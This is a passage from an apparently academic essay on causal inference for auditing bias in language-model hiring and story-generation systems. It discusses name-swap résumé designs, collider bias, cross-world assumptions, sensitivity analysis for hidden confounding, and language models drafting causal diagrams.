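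The null result also depends on leaving out the English-only speech. For that speech, perceiving the candidate as Hispanic raised the rating by 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20), so giving English speeches enough weight would have made the all-else-equal effect positive. The accent also influenced which race people perceived. When the White candidate spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% of listeners took him to be Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke only English. This supports Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim that people do not perceive race separately from everything else about a person.

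### When the decision-maker is a language model

The perception reply suits language models well, because they receive only text. A fictional applicant has no race beyond what the text conveys, so the question of whether the model has perceived it correctly doesn't arise. The worry about flooding a city with applications doesn't apply either. An auditor can submit a million résumés from people called Jamal without changing what the model associates with the name, as long as each prompt starts a new conversation and the developer doesn't retrain the model.

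The modularity argument also doesn't undermine the basic bias effect. In the résumé example, the name and the years of experience are both text, and an auditor can change either without changing the other. So the 3-point effect of the name is well defined regardless of what race is.

The argument is a stronger objection to the arrows from group membership to names, education and experience, and so to dividing a gap into direct and indirect effects. If education is part of what race consists of, an "indirect effect of race through education" does not pass through something separate from race, and the "direct effect" is the effect of race with part of it removed. An analyst could calculate the same numbers, but would need to describe them as the contributions of particular traits rather than as different effects of race.

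Language models may also represent race in the thick sense the critics describe. They learn about racial groups from text in which names, neighbourhoods, universities and crimes occur together. If a name activates a feature like the one Ahsan and Wallace found, which combined Black identity with cocaine use, the model may process the rest of the résumé differently, much as the witch's hat changed what the audience saw. Researchers could test this by comparing the activations for "Howard University" in two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, which appears earlier in the text. A difference would show that the name changed how the model represents the university, but not that this change affected the model's decision.

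Researchers can also use language models to approximate an experiment that nobody can run on a society. Mossé and colleagues give the example of a child, Oona, whose parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones*. They distinguish asking whether her parents would let her if she were an adult from asking whether they would let her if the norms of childhood were different. Audits of discrimination usually address the first kind of question by changing the applicant. A developer could approach the second kind by editing or retraining a model to weaken its associations with a group, then submitting the same applicant again.

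### The résumés that each effect requires

The requirement of precision, that an edit change only the words that carry the variable, amounts to choosing the all-else-equal effect. It makes v the same in both versions, so any trait that critics regard as part of race stays fixed unless it is the cue itself. The two effects require different pairs of résumés:

| Effect | First résumé | Second résumé |
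|---|---|---|
| All else equal | Greg Miller, Georgetown University, seven years' experience | Jamal Miller, Georgetown University, seven years' experience |
| Within race | Greg Miller, Georgetown University, eight years' experience | Jamal Miller, Howard University, six years' experience |

The language model in the résumé example starts at 50, adds 4 points for each year of experience and subtracts 3 for a name like Jamal. If we ignore the university, it would score the first pair 78 and 75, a difference of −3 points, and the second pair 82 and 71, a difference of −11. The second pair is badly confounded by the usual standard, but by Leavitt's it is one observation from a legitimate comparison between typical members of two groups.

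One pair is not enough to measure the within-race effect, because most Black graduates did not go to Howard. Suppose a model ignores names and experience but scores Howard graduates 6 points below Georgetown graduates. The second pair would differ by 6 points. If 15% of the Black applicants and none of the White ones went to Howard, and everyone else went to Georgetown, the within-race effect would be only −0.9 points. An auditor who gave every Black applicant a Howard degree would be testing an unrealistic group and would overstate the effect. The résumés need realistic proportions, like those Yu, Park and Moon took from US population data for *PopResume*.

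If the auditor chooses proportions that give each name the average experience of the applicants who have it, 6.2 and 7.8 years, the within-race effect in the résumé example is −9.4 points, the same gap that a correlational audit would find. The two agree because this language model receives only the name and the experience, so no other difference between the applicants can affect the score. Experience accounts for 6.4 of the 9.4 points. Whether that portion is a distortion or part of the effect of race depends on what the auditor takes race to be.

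A within-race test still requires precision, but for a longer list of traits. Spelling, layout and length should stay the same, while the university and experience may change because the auditor has decided in advance that they should. The auditor faces the same decision about what a name suggests. Dafoe and colleagues require that a cue leave readers' other beliefs unchanged, and Leavitt splits this requirement in two. If a name makes a model infer a lower social class without changing the race it perceives, dividing the name's effect by the share of cases in which perceived race changed gives the wrong answer. But if the name changes perceived race and class together, the result is a valid estimate of an effect of race that includes the associated class. Only an auditor who wants the all-else-equal effect needs to rule out the second case.

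An employer can use the first pair of résumés to test whether a screening system treats equally qualified applicants alike. Finding out how the system will treat the Black and White applicants the employer is likely to receive takes many pairs like the second. Someone who considers experience a legitimate qualification but sees the choice of university as part of race could hold experience fixed and let the university vary, which is much like exempting a mediator. An auditor who runs the model on every combination of name, university and experience can calculate all three effects from the same scores.

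## Which assumptions can be checked

An auditor who runs a model on every combination of name, university and experience knows that no other factor determined which résumé got which name. An analyst who splits a gap into causal parts, using survey data or stories a model wrote on its own, doesn't have this control and must rely on assumptions. Data can contradict some of these assumptions but not others.

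| Assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| Nothing influences both the cue and the rest of the prompt | Design secures it, if every prompt appears with every cue |
| Nothing hidden influences both the mediators and the outcome | Design secures it, if the auditor also sets the mediators |
| The cue conveys the intended group | Data can refute it, through a manipulation check |
| Both groups occur with every combination of the other variables (overlap) | Data can refute it |
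| A missing arrow means no influence | Data can refute it in some diagrams |
| The model treats an income in the prompt like one it wrote itself | A further experiment can refute it |
| A person's outcome in one group is independent of the mediators they would have had in the other | No data can settle it |

Poor overlap is easy to detect and can ruin an estimate. In one test by Okanović and colleagues, Gemma 4-31B predicted people's race or sex from the rest of their profile, using prompts that listed the probability of each answer. For one set of outcomes, the average error in the estimated gap was 1,076 percentage points, although no real gap can exceed 100. The researchers traced this error to weak overlap in the drug survey.

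Missing arrows can be tested because of what Kasirzadeh and Smart call the causal Markov condition. Once a variable's direct causes are known, the variable should be independent of everything else that it doesn't influence. The résumé example has no arrow from group to score, so the diagram is wrong if applicants with the same name and experience have different average scores in the two groups.

The standard fairness model can't fail this kind of test. It connects every pair of variables among the protected attribute, confounders, mediators and outcome, so it implies no independence that a survey could contradict. The survey would fit the diagram equally well if the analyst had classed a mediator as a confounder or overlooked a hidden cause.

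### A diagram with a variable missing

Suppose a language model writes stories about characters from two groups. The group X in the prompt is 0 or 1 with equal probability. U is 1 if the model writes a story of hardship and 0 if it doesn't. Both values of U are equally likely, and U is independent of X. W is 1 if the character is poor, which happens if X or U is 1. Y is 1 if the character uses drugs, which happens exactly when U is 1, so the group has no effect on drug use. Each row of the table describes a quarter of the stories.

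| Group (X) | Hardship (U) | Poor (W) | Drug use (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Half the characters in each group use drugs, so the overall gap is correctly zero. But an analyst who leaves U out of the diagram and compares poor characters finds that all of them use drugs in group 0 and only half in group 1. The analyst reports that belonging to group 1 directly lowers drug use by 50 percentage points. Since the overall gap is zero, the analyst also has to report an indirect effect of +50 points through poverty. Both effects are really zero. (This split changes the mediator before the group. The opposite order would require characters in group 1 who aren't poor, and there are none.)

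The error arises because poverty has two causes. A poor character in group 0 must be in a hardship story, but a character in group 1 is poor in any story. Comparing only poor characters therefore creates an association between group and hardship that doesn't exist across all the stories. Statisticians call a variable like W a collider because two arrows point to it.

No one can tell from the recorded data that the analyst is wrong, because a different set of equations, without U, would produce the same combinations of X, W and Y in the same proportions. In those equations, poverty increases drug use and belonging to group 1 reduces it by exactly enough to cancel the difference.

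Some researchers would reject these equations for violating faithfulness, the second condition that Kasirzadeh and Smart describe. It requires any independence in the data to come from the structure of the diagram, not from a coincidence such as exact cancellation. But analysts split gaps partly to find effects that cancel out, so ruling out cancellation in advance would be odd. The argument also relies on exact independence, which even a slight effect of group on drug use would remove.

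### When a hidden cause affects a language-model test

An experiment can distinguish the two sets of equations, though nobody could run it on a society. The auditor specifies both group and poverty in the prompt, in every combination, and leaves only the drug use to the model. If hardship stories caused the pattern, half the characters in each group will use drugs. If the direct effect is real, poor characters in group 1 will use drugs less often than poor characters in group 0.

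Plečko's first mixed dataset, in which the model added only marijuana use to a survey respondent's record, has similar protection. Whatever shaped the respondent's income could not also affect the model's answer, because the model received no other information about that person. The protection disappears when the model writes both income and marijuana use in the same story, because a shared persona or style could influence both. This is another possible reason why the direct effect of race was +4.3 points in Gemma 3 27B's stories but −3.8 points in the survey.

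A language model draws each token from probabilities that depend on the text so far. A shared persona must therefore appear in the text, for instance as an occupation or a neighbourhood, either in the story or in any reasoning the model writes before it. An analyst could record these details and adjust for them. If the race in the prompt also influences the persona, the persona is another mediator, and including it changes which effects count as direct.

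The analyst could also copy the education and income from each finished story into a new prompt and have the model regenerate the marijuana use. If the new answers differ from the originals for characters with the same listed facts, something else connected income to marijuana use in the first stories, or the model responds differently to facts in a prompt than to facts it wrote itself. In either case, one of the assumptions behind the split would be false.

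### Independence across incompatible worlds

Even without a shared persona, the direct effect depends on Y(1, W₀), the outcome for someone with group 1's label but the mediators they would have had in group 0. Plečko's proof that ordinary data can identify the average of Y(1, W₀) requires Y(1, w) to be independent of W₀ among people with the same confounders. This is a cross-world assumption because it relates a person's outcome in group 1 to the mediators the same person would have in group 0.

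Two hypothetical societies show why no experiment can test this assumption. In both, half of all applicants would have a degree if they were in group 0, and nobody in group 0 gets an interview. Whether an applicant would have a degree in group 1 is unrelated to whether they would have one in group 0.

- In society A, half of the applicants would get an interview in group 1 whatever their file said about a degree. These applicants are no more likely than the others to have a degree in group 0.
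- In society B, an applicant in group 1 gets an interview only if the file matches the education they would have had in group 0.

If researchers assigned groups and degrees at random, they would find in both societies that 50% of group 1 get an interview, with or without a degree. But the average of Y(1, W₀) is 50% in society A and 100% in society B, so the direct effect is twice as large in B. Society B is far-fetched, but an analyst who dismisses it relies on judgement.

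Auditors of language models can avoid the assumption by estimating a slightly different quantity. They can have the model write an education for a character in group 0, copy it into a prompt about a character in group 1, and have the model write the outcome. Repeating this many times measures how the model treats group 1 characters when their education follows group 0's distribution. The resulting direct and indirect effects may not add up exactly to the overall gap, but every part of the calculation comes from text the model has produced.

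### Whether a language model has one causal model

Okanović and colleagues assume that, for a fixed language model, prompt and sampling settings, the attributes in its stories come from the equations of an SCM. They don't test this assumption. A language model answers each question separately, and its answers need not fit a single joint distribution of sex, education and salary.

An auditor can test whether two sets of a model's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives high salaries to 60% of men and 40% of women. The odds of a high salary are 1.5 for men and 0.67 for women, so their ratio is 2.25. When the auditor supplies the salary and asks for the sex, the model outputs "man" for 80% of high earners and 50% of low earners. The odds of "man" are 4 for high earners and 1 for low earners, so their ratio is 4. The two ratios would be equal in any real population, so no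 group of men and women could match both sets of answers.

Results from Okanović and colleagues suggest such mismatches but don't prove them. They compared the gap on the last attribute in each profile with the gap in the reference data. The average error for Qwen3-4B was 10.3 percentage points when it generated whole profiles and 30.7 points when it predicted the person's race or sex from the rest of the profile. The error also increased for the other three models, for example from 4.1 to 10.3 points for Llama 3-8B. However, the profiles in the prediction task came from the reference data, and even a coherent model could produce a different gap for a different set of profiles.

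The error also depended on the prompt's wording. Instructing Qwen3-4B to reason before guessing raised its error from 30.7 to 60.9 points, although weak overlap may have inflated both figures. An estimated causal effect therefore describes a model and a prompt together. This is a bigger problem for claims about what a model "believes" about race and income than for a simple name swap, because the bias effect of a name swap already refers to a particular set of prompts.

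A model needs less coherence for Plečko's decomposition than it would to answer questions consistently in any order. The decomposition multiplies the model's probabilities in causal order, first for race and age, then education and income, then the outcome. The product is always a valid joint distribution, but it may not match the distribution of stories that the model writes when it generates everything at once.

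### Errors in reading the stories

The software that turns stories into data also affects every estimate. Plečko's software labeled 3.6% of the clear cases differently from a human reader. If it made mistakes equally often in both groups and in both directions, a true 10-point gap would appear as 9.3 points. But if the groups were the same size and every mistake wrongly recorded drug use in one of them, the mistakes would create a 7.2-point gap where none existed, which is larger than the 4.3-point direct effect in Gemma's stories. The comparison with the human reader found only about five mistakes across six attributes, too few to show how they were distributed between groups.

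Okanović and colleagues had up to four stories for each profile and kept the first in which the annotator could identify every requested attribute. This rule discards unclear stories, so it could distort the measured difference between groups if a model is vaguer about drug use when it describes one of them.

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) calculated how much imperfect data could distort conventional fairness measures. They examined 14 standard datasets for three problems: an outcome label that only approximates the real outcome, people missing from the data, and outcomes that depend on another of the organisation's own policies. For instance, a bank's interest rates affect whether its borrowers repay. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

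Fawkes and colleagues studied a system trained on the Adult income records to have equal error rates across groups. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing, the true difference in error rates could be as large as the measure allows. This is a worst case, because the errors would have to occur in the most damaging places. The researchers also found that comparing how often each group receives a positive decision was more robust than comparing error rates. A hiring test with yes-or-no answers has a similar advantage, since the auditor can read the decision directly.

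### How much hidden confounding would overturn a finding

An analyst who can't rule out a hidden cause can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the result. In the simplest case, the false direct effect equals the hidden cause's effect on the outcome times the difference in its frequency between the two groups at the same level of the mediators. In the hardship example, this is 1 × 0.5, or 50 points. If hardship stories raised marijuana use by 30 points, they would have to be about 14 percentage points more common among minority characters with the same education and income to explain Gemma's 4.3 points. Someone who has read the stories can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

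This approach dates back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied it to counterfactual fairness, which counts every effect of a protected attribute as bias. They stress that the analyst has to vary the assumed strength of the hidden cause, because the true strength usually can't be determined from the data.

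The researchers first built a model to predict law students' grades, assuming that no hidden factor affected both earlier grades and admission test scores. They then assumed that the noise terms for those two variables were correlated, worked out what each student's record would have been if the student were of another race, and measured how much the supposedly fair prediction changed. The average squared change rose noticeably at small correlations, then only gradually until the correlation reached about 0.9. The researchers suspect that a small error in their equations caused the early rise.

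Kilbertus and colleagues report that conventional predictors were less fair at every level of confounding. But they measured those predictors' fairness by how far their output differed from the fair predictor's, not by how much it changed with race. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much protection the fair predictor offers.

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) calculates the largest and smallest direct, indirect and spurious effects compatible with a chosen strength of unobserved confounding, Γ. At Γ = 1, there is no unobserved confounding. At Γ = 2, with two groups of equal size, a hidden trait can be up to a third more or less common in either group than among comparable people overall.

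In tests on synthetic data, a conventional predictor had a direct effect between 0.06 and 0.14. A predictor trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden confounding still had a direct effect of 0.05 to 0.06, although the results varied considerably between training runs. Training against the worst case reduced the effect to between 0.00 and 0.01.

Schröder and colleagues consider only hidden causes that link the protected attribute to another variable. An auditor who assigns the group in each prompt has already ruled out such confounding, both direct and indirect. The hardship in the example affects both poverty and drug use but is unrelated to the group, so Schröder and colleagues' bounds don't account for it. Analysts of generated stories need a sensitivity analysis for hidden causes shared by the mediators and the outcome.

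A diagram can pass a sensitivity analysis and still be wrong. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, measured the share of synthetic credit applicants whose decision changed when their gender changed along forbidden paths only. With a direct penalty for women, the share was 43.0%. Under the strongest hidden confounding they tried, the lower end of the interval was still about 21%, far above their limit of 5%. But deleting the arrow from gender to the decision from the diagram reduced the measured share to 1.2%. This follows almost from the definition, since the measure counts only paths in the diagram, but it means that a company could pass the test by leaving out that arrow.

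Another of their results is hard to accept. They report that a penalty for applicants over 55 changed 38.6% of decisions by using age as a proxy for gender. But age doesn't depend on gender in their equations, so changing an applicant's gender couldn't change whether the penalty applied.

### Who draws the diagram

Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that institutions commit to a diagram before they deploy a system, so that they can't choose a convenient one after a complaint. Committing early doesn't make the diagram's assumptions accurate. For their own diagram, two experts worked independently and then resolved their differences using official guidance and earlier research. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts scored 0.81 on which arrows to include and 0.74 on which arrows were acceptable. These scores come from only two people and one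 credit problem. They also measure only agreement, so they can't detect a mistake that both experts made.

Language models can propose diagrams too. For each of 12 problems, such as lending and university admissions, Okanović and colleagues gave five models the protected attribute and a list of the other variables' names. The models had to separate background variables from those the attribute might affect, and put the second group in causal order. Each model was given each problem five times, with the names in different orders. GPT-6 Astra matched the reference diagram in 51 of 60 attempts, Gemma 4-31B in 36 and Llama 3-8B in 7.

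Astra's nine misses came from two problems, and the researchers consider its alternatives plausible. In the problem about salary, Astra placed the type of employer before working hours five times, while the reference had the opposite order. Both variables are mediators in either order, so the split into direct, indirect and spurious effects stays the same. In the problem about content moderation, Astra swapped the order of two mediators once, which also leaves the split unchanged. But three times it treated the content of a message as a background variable, while the reference treated it as something the author's language influences. Astra's version would turn part of an indirect effect into a spurious one. Which version is right depends on whether "content" means what the author intended to say or what the author wrote, and the variable's name doesn't specify this.

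The test was easier than drawing a diagram from scratch. The template added every arrow from earlier variables to later ones, so the models did not have to decide which influences were absent. They also did not have to suggest important variables missing from the list. The researchers drafted 10 of the 12 reference diagrams with a language model's help and then revised them by hand, and that help may have made the diagrams more predictable. A model could save an analyst time on the first draft, but the hidden hardship in the earlier example would not have been on its list.

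### From test prompts to real use

Even a correctly measured effect applies only to the prompts in the test. Suppose a name lowers the scores of short résumés by 3 points and doesn't affect long ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, the average effect would be 1.5 points. If 90% of the résumés an employer receives are long, the average effect for that employer would be 0.3 points.

Realistic details in a prompt can change the result considerably. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared once the prompts described a company or limited the number of candidates. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested rarely identified a prompt as a fairness test when the profiles differed in quality as well as in name. Researchers wrote the prompts in both studies, so even the more realistic versions only approximate what an employer's system receives.

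Who is included in the test also matters. Fawkes and colleagues argue that a fairness measure should at least refer to the population the organisation uses the system on. Even that population may be too narrow, because applicants who expect discrimination may avoid an employer, and those who do apply may not be typical.

A score also affects an applicant only through someone's decision. If an employer interviews everyone with at least 75 points, a 3-point penalty matters only to applicants who would otherwise score from 75 to just under 78. If those applicants make up 10% of everyone with the disadvantaged name, that group's interview rate falls by 10 percentage points. A recruiter who reviews the rejected applications might reverse some of those decisions, or might trust the scores and add their own bias.

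An employer can answer much of the question by running copies of real applications through its own system, with its usual instructions and only the names changed. This shows how names affect the scores of its actual applicants. To learn how the scores affect interviews, it would also have to vary what recruiters see, for example by showing some of them the score and others only the application.
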